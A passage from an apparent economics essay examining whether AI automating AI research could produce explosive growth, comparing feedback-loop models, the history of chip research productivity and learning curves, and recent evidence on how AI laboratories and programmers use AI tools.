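| Other research | 5% | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Production of goods and services | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 1.15 to 1.63 |

The lower figure for software comes from the chess program Stockfish. With that figure, automating all software research would not cause an explosion by itself, but adding the 5 per cent elsewhere raises the total above one. Hardware accounts for three-quarters of this increase because chip research has had such a high return in the past.

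In this case, Davidson and colleagues' 2026 simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years. The quantities in the model become infinite, so, as in the minimal model, something in the equations would have to change before then.

The total loop gain determines whether the system explodes, but the date also depends on how fast the technology is improving at the start. In the minimal model, with a loop gain of 1.2 and a price initially falling by 20 per cent a year, the price reached zero in 34 years. If the price of AI capital initially fell to a third of its level each year, the same loop gain would bring it to zero in about 7 years. A forecast of six years therefore requires a loop gain only moderately above the threshold, provided that AI starts from roughly its recent pace of improvement and nothing slows the process.

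The equations of the 2025 version largely rule out bottlenecks because they combine AI and people with an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, which keeps s constant however lopsided the mix becomes. Davidson and colleagues address this in the 2026 paper and find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough. The required speed can be calculated.

### The tasks that machines do badly

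Suppose research needs two tasks of equal importance. AI does one of them, in amount M, and people do the other, in amount H. With σ = 0.5,

effort = 1 ÷ (½/M + ½/H)

If both amounts are one, effort is one. If M becomes infinite, the first term in the bracket disappears and effort is 2H, so making AI infinitely good at half the work only doubles research effort.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share v of total cost, and nothing else changes, output rises by the factor

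(1/(1 − v))^(σ/(1 − σ))

They apply the model to the whole economy. Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent if σ is 0.3. They use a third of GDP as a rough stand-in for all cognitive work, and automating it in the same way would raise GDP by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3.

These results assume that nothing else changes, so the people whose tasks the machines took over do not move to the remaining tasks. If they did move and were equally good at those tasks, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ), as in the model of Aghion and colleagues, and automating half of research would quadruple effort instead of doubling it. A laboratory can probably reassign its engineers more easily than an economy can turn programmers into electricians, so the small numbers for GDP may not apply to AI research,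 though the gain would still be finite.

In the two-task example, s is the share of the bracket that comes from AI's task, and it starts at one half. As M grows relative to H, AI's task becomes abundant and each additional unit is worth less than the last. The table compares this case, in which the division of tasks stays fixed, with one in which some tasks move from people to AI as M grows.

| AI input per researcher (start = 1) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
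|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of research, s, if no more tasks move | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Research effort in that case (start = 1) | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| Share of tasks AI must do to keep s at 50% | 50% | 76% | 91% | 97% |
| Research effort in that case (start = 1) | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

With η = 1.5, the loop gain starts at 0.75. If no more tasks move, it is down to 0.14 once each researcher has ten times as much AI. (This is a steeper drop than in the earlier example where the price of AI fell tenfold, because with σ = 0.5 laboratories would respond to that price by using only about three times as much AI per researcher.)

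The third row of the table follows from a condition that Aghion and colleagues derive. For s to stay constant, the ratio of automated to human tasks has to grow at (1 − σ) times the growth rate of AI input per researcher. When AI already does most tasks, the number left to humans must shrink at roughly that rate. If AI input per researcher grows tenfold over a decade, laboratories have to automate about 11 per cent of the remaining tasks each year when σ is 0.5, and about 15 per cent when it is 0.3. If AI input per researcher grows tenfold every year, they have to automate 68 and 80 per cent respectively.

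Any constant pace of automation therefore rules out an explosion. When the loop accelerates, AI input eventually grows too fast for the automation of tasks to keep up. After that, s falls, and growth settles at the steady rate in the formula above, which was 15 per cent a year in the example. Growth can keep accelerating only if laboratories automate a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year, or finish automating all of them.

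This makes the finding about bottlenecks in Davidson and colleagues less reassuring (or less alarming) than it may sound. To be "sufficiently fast", automation has to speed up as AI does. It might, since better AI can do more tasks as well as doing the same tasks more cheaply. But a model that assumes the pace of automation can't be used to test whether it would.

### What past automation implies about the pace

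Jones and Tonetti's main contribution is to determine the pace of automation within the model, after measuring its past pace. Their paper is preliminary, and they warn that the numbers may change.

In this framework, each task can use labour or capital, and a firm switches to machines when they become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of switching, so the firm gains nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. A farm that replaced its last threshing worker with a machine of equal cost was no better off that year, but would have been better off twenty years later because threshing machines had improved.

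Measuring this requires knowing which tasks were automated and when, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated at various dates, a step they call "heroic". They combined these estimates with official data on output, capital and labour, and set σ at 0.3. They find that in American private business, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, at least 87 per cent of total factor productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost.

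These results depend heavily on the estimates from ChatGPT. If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and in the software industry it turns negative. The choice of σ matters less. With σ at 0.1, the lost growth is still at least 57 per cent.

The computer industry is the closest to the upstream sector and has the fastest-improving machines, but automating further tasks may account for a smaller share of its productivity growth than in retailing or car manufacturing. Its machines improved at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, yet freezing automation in 1987 would have reduced productivity growth by as little as 20 per cent. Other sources, such as better product quality, could account for up to 9 percentage points of growth a year.

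For the forecast, Jones and Tonetti add an equation for ideas. Research uses a share of total output, and new ideas make machines better at all the tasks they can do and people slightly better at theirs. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks and output rises, which leaves more to spend on research. This is the economic loop of Davidson and colleagues, except that here the model determines the pace of automation.

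They run the model with two sets of numbers. One assumes that machines everywhere keep improving as they have in private business generally, and the other that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. For each set, they try three assumptions about the hardest tasks: machines eventually do all of them, machines never do the last 3 per cent, or the human share approaches zero without reaching it.

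With the private-business numbers, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075. The three assumptions about the hardest tasks give nearly the same path for about 75 years, even though one eventually leads to explosive growth and another to growth of about half a per cent a year. With the computer-industry numbers, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and is close to 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

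Jones and Tonetti condense all this into one number, Φ, which works like the loop gain. For the case where the human share of tasks dwindles towards zero,

Φ = return to research × (effect of ideas on people + effect of ideas on machines × capital's share of income ÷ labour's share)

The return to research is one third. A 1 per cent increase in ideas makes people 0.5 per cent more productive at their tasks and machines 4.13 per cent more productive, and capital's share of income settles at about 36 per cent. These values give a Φ of 0.95. With the computer-industry numbers, the same increase in ideas makes machines 9.96 per cent more productive, and Φ is 2.06.

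The figure of 0.95 for Φ is much less secure than the forecast built on it might suggest. If capital's long-run share were 38 per cent instead of 36, Φ would reach one, and Jones and Tonetti put the actual share at 42 per cent in 2023. (The draft derives the 36 per cent from a parameter it gives as 3.46, which would imply 41 per cent and a Φ above one. The value printed for the neighbouring parameter, 3.93, does give 36 per cent, so the two were probably swapped.) Even with Φ at 0.95, growth approaches 19 per cent a year in the very long run, but it rises so slowly that it stays modest for the next fifty years.

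The effect of weak links is clearest in the timing. For the computer-industry case, a simplified one-variable formula predicts the explosion 23 years after the start. In the full simulation, it takes about 40 years because firms first have to automate the tasks machines do worst.

### When better AI makes research less productive

All of these models assume that more AI never hurts research. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*. In their model, AI condenses existing knowledge into a smaller amount of refined knowledge, and only people can combine the refined pieces into new ideas.

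Research productivity is highest when people have a moderate amount of material, because with too little they have few pieces to combine, and with too much they can't take it in. Better AI condenses material more, which helps researchers who are overloaded but can deprive others of something they would have used. Mi and colleagues give the example of grooves that engineers designed for space shuttle runways, which later made ordinary roads safer. A specialised tool that summarised research for road builders might well have discarded the runway literature as irrelevant.

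The effect of faster AI progress on research productivity depends on where the economy starts. When researchers have very little refined knowledge to work with, faster progress ends up giving them more, because the stock of knowledge also grows faster, and their productivity rises. Productivity also rises when researchers are overloaded, because AI relieves the overload. Between these two cases, faster progress lowers productivity, which Mi and colleagues call an AI trap.

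Long-run growth still increases in the trap, because more people go into research. If faster AI progress raised growth from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year while research productivity fell by 3 per cent, the economy would need about 13 per cent more researchers. Someone who looked only at growth would wrongly conclude that AI had raised research productivity.

The trap may matter less in practice, because researchers in the model have to work with whatever the AI gives them. If they could also easily read the original material, better AI would not leave them worse off, and a laboratory that noticed its tools discarding useful results could change the tools. Mi and colleagues describe the trap as a waste of social intelligence, but they solve for the allocation that a benevolent planner would choose, so reallocating people could not improve the outcome in the model. The model also takes progress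 in AI as given, so it has no feedback from research to AI.

Still, if something similar were true of AI laboratories, an increase in AI would lower research effort, at least for a while. The minimal model would represent this as a negative s, and each improvement in AI would slow the next. A laboratory's accounts wouldn't show this effect, because the share of the budget spent on AI can't be negative.

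### Where the models part

| Model | Can AI replace people in research? | What sets the pace of automation | Return to research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | Task by task, σ below one in the main case | Assumed | Left open | Steady growth, or an explosion if machines do every task and the return is above one |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2025 calibration | Yes, σ equal to one | Assumed | 0.32 in general, about 1 in software, 5 in hardware | Explosion if the loops sum to more than one |
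| Jones and Tonetti | Task by task, σ of 0.3 | Machines becoming cheaper than people | One third | Growth of 2.5% by 2075, or infinite income before 2060 |
| Mi and colleagues | Only in condensing knowledge | No automation of tasks | Depends on how much material researchers face | Faster growth, but research productivity may fall |

Models disagree about the return to research partly because they look at different kinds of research. Jones and Tonetti use a figure for ideas in the economy as a whole, where progress has required ever more researchers. Davidson and colleagues use separate, much higher figures for chips and software. Tripling the return in the formula for Φ would triple Φ and put even the private-business case far above the threshold. The chip and software figures are the relevant ones for the price of AI capital, provided that past returns in those fields continue.

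The models also differ on which inputs research needs. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses a share of general output, so a shortage of electricians or nurses anywhere in the economy slows research along with everything else. In the software part of the model by Davidson and colleagues, research needs only researchers and AI. An AI laboratory is somewhere between the two, because most of its work happens on computers but it also needs new data centres, which require electricians.

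If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is one, the loop gain stays constant, but if σ is below one, the gain falls unless laboratories keep finding more for AI to do. None of the models includes a measurement of σ inside an AI laboratory, or of how quickly AI is taking over the remaining research tasks there. The bottleneck algebra implies that the most useful thing to know is how that rate compares with the growth in AI input per researcher.

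## Did using computers to design computers make computing cheaper faster?

Engineers have used computers to design computers for more than half a century. They simulate circuits before building them and use software to position transistors, which are far too numerous to place by hand. Computing is therefore the longest record of an upstream sector using its own output. Relative to consumer goods, a computer of constant quality has become about 3,000 times cheaper since 1970, or roughly 16 per cent a year. Business equipment as a whole became cheaper by about 4 per cent a year after the Second World War, according to *Accounting for Growth* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 2001).

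The use of computers to design computers doesn't necessarily explain why computing became cheaper. Economists have two older explanations for the falling price of machines, and neither involves designing them with computers.

### Two explanations without a design loop

One explanation is learning by doing, which means that people get better at making something by making it. Kenneth Arrow built a theory of growth on this idea in 1962. As Greenwood and Jovanovic describe it, the learning happens in the industries that make capital goods and uses up no resources, because everybody is busy producing and nobody does research. A common way to write it is

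A = constant × Q^r

where Q is the number of units the industry has produced so far. If input costs stay constant and competition pushes prices down to cost, the price is proportional to Q^(−r). Economists usually quote the learning rate, 1 − 2^(−r), which is the percentage fall in cost each time Q doubles. An r of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20 per cent.

The other explanation is research. Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, argued that better capital goods were an important source of post-war American growth, and the 60 per cent estimate mentioned earlier is theirs. They took the improvement in capital goods as given. Krusell (1998), in *Investment-Specific R&D and the Decline in the Relative Price of Capital*, explained it by having the producers of capital goods do research. Each producer decides how many people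 to hire to improve the machine it sells. Long-run growth in his model depends on how much research firms do, and the simplest equation with that property is

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ

This is the minimal model's research equation with no AI and with β set to zero, so improvements never get harder to find.

Both explanations make today's price depend on the past. If learning is responsible, every chip ever made counts equally, whoever bought it, and closing all the research departments for a year would not affect the price as long as the factories kept running. If research is responsible, the price depends on the total research done so far, and sales matter only because they pay for that research.

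It is hard to tell from economy-wide data whether higher investment makes equipment cheaper or cheaper equipment raises investment. *The new view of growth and business cycles*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, points out that the relative price of equipment tends to fall most when the economy and investment are strong. Producers may learn faster when they sell more, or higher sales may pay for more research. Or firms may invest more because equipment has become cheaper.

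### Learning in memory chips

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), the best-known study of learning in the chip industry, uses much finer data. It follows 32 firms quarter by quarter from 1974 to 1992. The firms made DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and the data cover seven generations of DRAM chips, whose capacity grew from about 4,000 bits to about 16 million.

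Learning in this industry mostly means producing fewer defective chips. Early in a generation, as much as 90 per cent of output can be defective, and with experience the figure can fall below 10 per cent. If the cost of processing a batch stays the same, raising the share of good chips from 10 to 90 per cent cuts the cost of each good chip to a ninth.

Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. They assumed that each firm chooses how much to produce while taking its rivals' output as given. In that case

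cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ elasticity of demand)

where the elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1 per cent. They set it at 1.8. A firm with a fifth of the market then has costs equal to 89 per cent of the price. (Cost here is net of what the firm expects to save later by learning from today's output.) The formula matters because the first producer of a new generation starts with a monopoly, and its margin shrinks as others enter. A study that looked only at prices would count the shrinking margin as learning.

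They found learning rates between 10 and 27 per cent, with an average of 20. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. A firm can still learn more from its rivals in total if they make many more chips. If a firm has made 10 million chips and its competitors 90 million, its effective experience is 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37 million chips, of which 27 million come from its competitors' production.

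Learning hardly carried over from one generation of chips to the next. The effect was marginally significant in two of the seven generations and absent in the other five. Learning can explain a steep fall in the price of one kind of chip after its launch, but if firms start almost from scratch with each new kind, something else must explain five decades of falling prices.

Other studies disagree about how far this generalises. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found widespread learning between generations of EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds weaker learning in DRAM after accounting for firms that make several generations at once.

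*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* presents evidence that yields rise because engineers deliberately work on raising them, not simply because firms produce more chips. On that view, much of what looks like learning is research done on the factory floor. Irwin and Klenow could not separate learning from research because they had no data on what firms spent on research after production had started.

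Learning by doing creates a separate feedback loop through customer demand. With a learning rate of 20 per cent and a demand elasticity of 1.8, a 1 per cent fall in price eventually raises cumulative sales by 1.8 per cent, and the added experience lowers cost by another 0.58 per cent. Lower costs lead to more sales and further savings, until the initial 1 per cent fall has grown to about 2.4 per cent. This feedback is as strong as many of the loops in models of AI research, yet it would operate even if chip engineers did not use computers. An amplified fall in chip prices therefore does not prove that better design tools caused the amplification.

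### How outside progress passes for learning

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, doubts that learning curves measure learning. He argues that they confuse learning with technological progress from other sources, and so usually overstate its effect.

Suppose that outside progress, such as better materials or discoveries in physics, lowers costs by h per cent a year however much the industry produces. Learning lowers them further as output accumulates:

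rate of price decline = h + r × growth of Q

Attributing the whole decline to learning and dividing it by the growth of Q gives r + h ÷ (growth of Q), which overestimates r whenever there is outside progress.

The bias can produce a respectable learning rate from no learning at all. Let outside progress cut prices by 20 per cent a year and let r be zero. With an elasticity of 1.8, the falling price raises sales by 36 per cent a year, and suppose that demand grows by another 26 per cent for other reasons. Output and cumulative output then grow by 62 per cent a year. Dividing 20 by 62 gives 0.32, a learning rate of 20 per cent, which is the average that Irwin and Klenow found. The table keeps outside progress and the other growth in demand the same, and varies only the true amount of learning. (All growth rates are continuously compounded.)

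| True learning rate | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per year | 62% | 72% | 85% | 147% |
| Learning rate that a simple learning curve would show | 20% | 22% | 23% | 27% |

The true values in the top row vary by 20 percentage points, but the estimates in the bottom row vary by only 7. One can hardly infer the true value from the estimate, especially if the data are noisy.

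This objection seriously weakens the older estimates for chips. The industry's standard figure of 28 per cent came from comparing yearly average prices with total output from 1964 to 1975, without controlling for anything else. The objection applies less to Irwin and Klenow, who allow for a trend in costs and compare firms that had different amounts of experience at the same date. But they also report that an earlier study by Gruber found no significant learning in DRAM after controlling for time and current output.

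The same problem affects any search for a design loop that compares chip prices with the amount of computing chip designers use. Each has moved steadily in one direction for fifty years, so the two will be closely correlated whether or not one affects the other.

### Moore's law and the return to research

The research explanation has better evidence because companies report their research spending. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares this spending with progress in several fields. Its leading example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a processor doubles about every two years, or grows by 35 per cent a year.

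They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, and divided it by the average earnings of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers that the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 it rose 18-fold, or by 6.8 per cent a year. Since transistor counts kept growing at the same rate, research productivity fell by a factor of 18. (They repeat this figure in the version published in 2020.)

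The fall ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how conglomerates and unrelated projects are treated. For Intel alone it is about 350-fold, but much of that reflects the company's own growth, since in 1971 Intel was small and accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending.

These results rule out the simple equation given above for Krusell's explanation. If improvements never got harder to find, 18 times as much research would have made transistor counts grow much faster. They would have grown faster even with constant staff. When β is zero, the return to research is infinite, so any use of computing in research would have pushed the loop gain above one.

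The return to research, η, is the growth rate of transistor counts divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Inputs grew by about 7 per cent a year and transistor counts by 35 per cent, so η is 5. Bloom and colleagues give the equivalent figure for β, 0.2, assuming that λ is one. The ratio λ/β is 5 for other values of λ too. Davidson and colleagues also use 5 for hardware research. η rises to about 7 with the narrowest measure of research spending and falls to 2.6 with Intel's spending alone.

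An η of 5 is very high compared with other fields. For the American economy as a whole, β is 3.4, so η is about 0.3. Even so, research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues argue that demand for better chips was growing so fast that chip companies expanded their research much more quickly, and so used up the easier improvements sooner.

In the minimal model, however, the feedback works through prices rather than transistor counts. If we measure progress by the 16 per cent yearly fall in computer prices, and assume that research on the rest of the computer grew as fast as research on chips, η is only about 2.4. Evidently, some of the benefit of additional transistors never reached buyers, or took forms that price indexes don't capture.

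### The speed-up of the 1990s

In official American statistics, computer and chip prices fell unusually fast in the late 1990s and much more slowly from the mid-2000s. The speed-up looks like what a feedback loop would produce, and it came when design software was improving quickly.

More ordinary factors could also explain why computing prices fell faster. Chip companies were introducing new generations of manufacturing technology at shorter intervals, stronger competition was cutting into margins, and buyers' heavy spending on computers paid for more research. Each of these would speed up the decline for a while without making it self-reinforcing.

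The later slowdown is even harder to interpret because some of it may be measurement error. Many price indexes track the same model from one month to the next. Suppose a company sells a processor for $300, then releases one that is 40 per cent faster, also for $300, without changing the price of the old one. Neither model has become cheaper, so the index doesn't move, but a buyer now pays 29 per cent less for a given amount of processing. Economists have disputed the official figures for microprocessors for this reason. For ICT equipment more broadly, Byrne and Corrado calculated a corrected price decline for 2004 to 2015 that was almost four times the official one.

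The loop gain in computing was probably below one, whether the slowdown was real or mostly an error. If it was real, the speed-up did not sustain itself, even though chip companies kept increasing their research. If it was mostly an error, prices fell more evenly than the official figures suggest, but they still did not fall faster and faster. In the minimal model, an 18-fold rise in research inputs would have made the rate of improvement many times higher if the loop gain had been exactly one, and higher still if it had been above one.

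Research productivity in the wider American economy followed a similar pattern. Bloom and colleagues find that it rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, because productivity growth increased more than research spending did. By the 2000s, research productivity was lower than in the 1980s.

### What the better tools did

Better design tools could have had a large effect even with a loop gain below one. The 18-fold fall in research productivity does not rule this out, because it is the net result of improvements getting harder to find and tools getting much better. Nobody has observed how far productivity would have fallen with the tools of 1971.

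The minimal model can separate the two if we know the share of the research budget that goes to computing, called s as for AI. If computing for research became cheaper as quickly as transistor counts rose, at 35 per cent a year, its price fell by a factor of about 3.4 million over 43 years. That factor raised to the power s is the gain in research from a fixed amount of spending, and the rise in difficulty is 18 times that gain.

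| Computing's share of the research budget | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in research per unit of spending | none | 2-fold | 4.5-fold | 20-fold | 91-fold |
| Rise in the difficulty of improvement | 18-fold | 38-fold | 81-fold | 365-fold | 1,600-fold |

Every column fits the measured 18-fold fall in research productivity equally well. In the first column, the tools had no effect. In the third, they made research four and a half times as effective, and without them the industry would have needed 81 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going, rather than 18 times.

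The third column also gives one possible estimate of how much the loop sped up progress in computing. If computing for research had stayed as expensive as it was in 1971, and research spending had grown as it did, transistor counts would in the long run have grown by about 23 per cent a year instead of 35, doubling every three years instead of every two.

These figures probably overstate the tools' effect. If computing for research became cheaper by 16 per cent a year, as computers in general did, the gain in the 10 per cent column is only twofold. Also, s may not have stayed constant. Chip research includes a lot of work that design software can't do, such as developing new materials and getting a new production line to work.

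Suppose, purely as an example, that design makes up 30 per cent of the cost of chip research and that software makes it twenty times cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution between design and the other work is one, the same budget now buys 2.5 times as much research. If it is 0.5, the budget buys 1.7 times as much. A software company could truthfully advertise the twentyfold saving, and the effect on research as a whole would still be modest. (The same applies to the AI tools that chip designers now use.)

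Comparing the cost of designing a modern chip with software and by hand is even less informative. The transistor count per researcher that the industry's budget could have hired rose by a factor of about 190,000, so designing today's chips by hand would be absurdly expensive. Without the software, companies would instead have designed simpler chips or repeated the same small circuit many times, so the software's benefit is the difference between those chips and the ones we have.

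Better evidence would come from comparing companies that adopted the same tools at different times for reasons unrelated to their engineers' skill. Even this comparison would miss part of the benefit, because late adopters could learn from early adopters' improved chips.

### Counting the loop twice

The figure of 5 for the return to research (η) may already include the feedback loop. Using it to calculate the loop gain, G = sη, could therefore count the feedback twice and make G too high. If AI did 30 per cent of chip research (s = 0.3), this calculation would give a G of 1.5, well above the threshold.

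The reason lies in how Bloom and colleagues measure research inputs. They divide all research spending, including spending on equipment, by wages. This suits their purpose, which is to find out whether a constant number of people can keep growth constant. But computing spending equal to one researcher's wage counts as one researcher in both 1971 and 2014, although it bought vastly more computing in 2014. The additional progress made possible by that computing shows up as higher research productivity.

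In the minimal model, cheaper AI for research reduced the exponent on A from β to b = β − sλ. Cheaper computing does the same here, with s as computing's share of research spending. A study that compares progress with total spending divided by wages therefore estimates b rather than β, and the return to research that it reports is

measured η = η ÷ (1 − G)

This return already includes the feedback, so multiplying it by s counts the feedback twice. The table shows how much difference that makes when the measured return is 5.

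| Computing's past share of research | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research without the loop, η | 4 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Actual loop gain | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Loop gain with double counting | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

At a share of 30 per cent, double counting makes a feedback loop that fades appear to explode. In general, it gives a calculated loop gain above one whenever the actual gain is above one half.

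There is a simple correction for forecasts. If AI raises the share of chip research that runs on computing, the loop gain passes one when

(new share − past share) × measured η > 1

With a measured η of 5, the share has to rise by 20 percentage points from its past level. If that level was 10 per cent, the threshold is 30 per cent; ignoring the past share would give 20. With the lower η of 2.4, based on computer prices, the share would have to rise by about 42 points if computing's past share stayed constant.

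Not every estimate of η needs this correction. If a study deflated spending on computing by the price of computing instead of by wages, its measure of inputs would rise as computing got cheaper, and its estimated return would exclude the feedback loop. Multiplying that return by the whole share would then be correct. Anyone who uses an η from another study in a forecast therefore needs to check how that study measured research inputs.

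Chip companies buy much of their design software from specialist firms, whose research Bloom and colleagues don't count. They note that useful ideas from other sectors will appear in their data as higher research productivity. Leaving out the software firms' research doesn't affect η if it grew at the same rate as research on chips. If it grew faster, so that total effort rose by, say, 9 per cent a year instead of 7, η would be 3.9.

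The simulation by Davidson and colleagues may count the loop twice, depending on what its 5 per cent automation of hardware research includes. They multiply the 5 per cent by a return of 5, which adds 0.25 to the total. This is correct if AI takes over 5 per cent of hardware research on top of what computers already did, because the measured return is then the starting point. If the 5 per cent includes simulation and layout software that engineers already used, some of the 0.25 is already in the past trend and can't speed up progress.

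## Does AI research become more productive as laboratories use more AI?

The history of chips can't show how strong the feedback is in AI research, where the tools are newer and do far more of the work. AI laboratories have published figures on how they use their own models, and a few studies cover programmers in general. Most of this evidence is about things that are easier to measure than research productivity, such as lines of code or the time a task takes.

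Research productivity, like total factor productivity, counts machines as well as people among the inputs. Suppose an improvement used to take 100 researcher-days at $2,000 a day and now takes 40, plus 400 days of work by agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Improvement per researcher-day has risen 2.5-fold. But if an agent costs $300 a day, the total cost is still $200,000, and the laboratory gets no more research for its money. It may still welcome the change, because it can often add computing faster than it can hire. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) makes the similar point that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each comparable improvement takes more total work.

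The agents' cost is too large to ignore. In mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days that comes to $150,000 and $1.75 million. (OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than the customer price.)

### Code, tasks and staff estimates

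Figures on who writes the code are the furthest removed from research productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The share depends on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90 per cent or more, including scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of the 90 per cent claim and put the share of merged lines at about 50 per cent, though it suggested the share would be closer to 90 per cent if all useful code were counted.

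Even an exact figure for the share of code written by AI would be a poor measure of productivity. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, have produced nearly all machine code for decades, but that share doesn't measure how productive programmers are.

Output per person is more informative. The number of lines each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Code output has also surged outside AI laboratories. Sunehag reports that GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, recorded more than five times as many code contributions in September 2026 as a year earlier. The world's programmers are unlikely to have become five times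 as productive in that time.

Anthropic has also tried to measure the share of its research and development that AI carries out. Its R&D Automation Index rates work on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26 per cent of the work had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates. Anthropic compiled the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such an index and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

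The index gives a crude first indication of how fast AI takes over tasks compared with the growth in AI input per researcher, a comparison that matters in models of automation. It doesn't measure how much research gets done. If we count work at AL4 as automated, the ratio of automated to human work rose at least 35-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported a 100-fold increase over a similar period in the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents. Suppose AI input per researcher also grew 100-fold at Anthropic. For AI's share of research to stay constant, the ratio would have had to rise 10-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and 25-fold if it is 0.3. The measured rise is larger than either, so on these numbers AI's share of research rose.

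However, both increases started from almost nothing, and people still supervise the work at AL4. With the same elasticity of 0.5, another 100-fold rise in AI input would require the automated share to go from 26 to 78 per cent.

In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 employees from its research teams about their productivity. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate should exclude work they did just because AI made it easy. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

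METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed a wider group of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The surveys differ in their respondents, the models those people used and the wording of the question, so the gap between 2 and 4 does not measure the advantage of working at a frontier laboratory. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in an earlier risk report. It found the survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and because people have difficulty judging such effects on their own work.

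### Timing developers with and without AI

METR's own trial shows how inaccurate such judgments can be. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took about 20 per cent longer when they could use it, as Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recounts.

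They also wrote more code when they could use AI. For the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without access to AI, the code added per task was an estimated 1.83 times as long when AI was allowed (range 1.22 to 2.57). Together, the two results imply that lines of code per hour rose by roughly half while completed tasks per hour fell by about a sixth.

The trial was small, and the developers in it used models that are now far out of date. Some of the slowdown probably came from inexperience with the tools, which is no longer much of a factor at a place like Anthropic. The result is therefore a poor guide to the effect of AI in 2026, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

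Developers had become so reluctant to work without AI that METR could not run a proper randomised trial of newer tools, which Kwa takes as a sign that the benefit is large. Their reluctance would also bias the result of any trial downward. Suppose AI halves the time needed for four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20 per cent. If the developer leaves three of those four tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of doing them by hand, the measured saving drops to 7 per cent.

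Observational studies avoid this problem, because nobody has to give up AI. In the largest, Daniotti and three co-authors (2026) analysed about 31 million contributions to open-source projects by some 160,000 developers from 2019 to 2024. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions, using functions from 2018 as examples of human work alongside AI-generated equivalents. They then compared each American developer's output across quarters, after removing trends that affected everybody.

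By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States. Going from no AI use to that level was associated with only 3.6 per cent more contributions per quarter. If all the AI-written functions had been additional to what people would have written, the number of functions would have risen by 41 per cent. Most of them evidently replaced code that people would have written themselves.

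The gain was 6.2 per cent for experienced developers, while beginners showed no significant gain even though they used AI more. Daniotti and co-authors suggest that experienced developers may spot mistakes in what AI writes faster. This would matter for laboratories, whose staff are mostly experienced.

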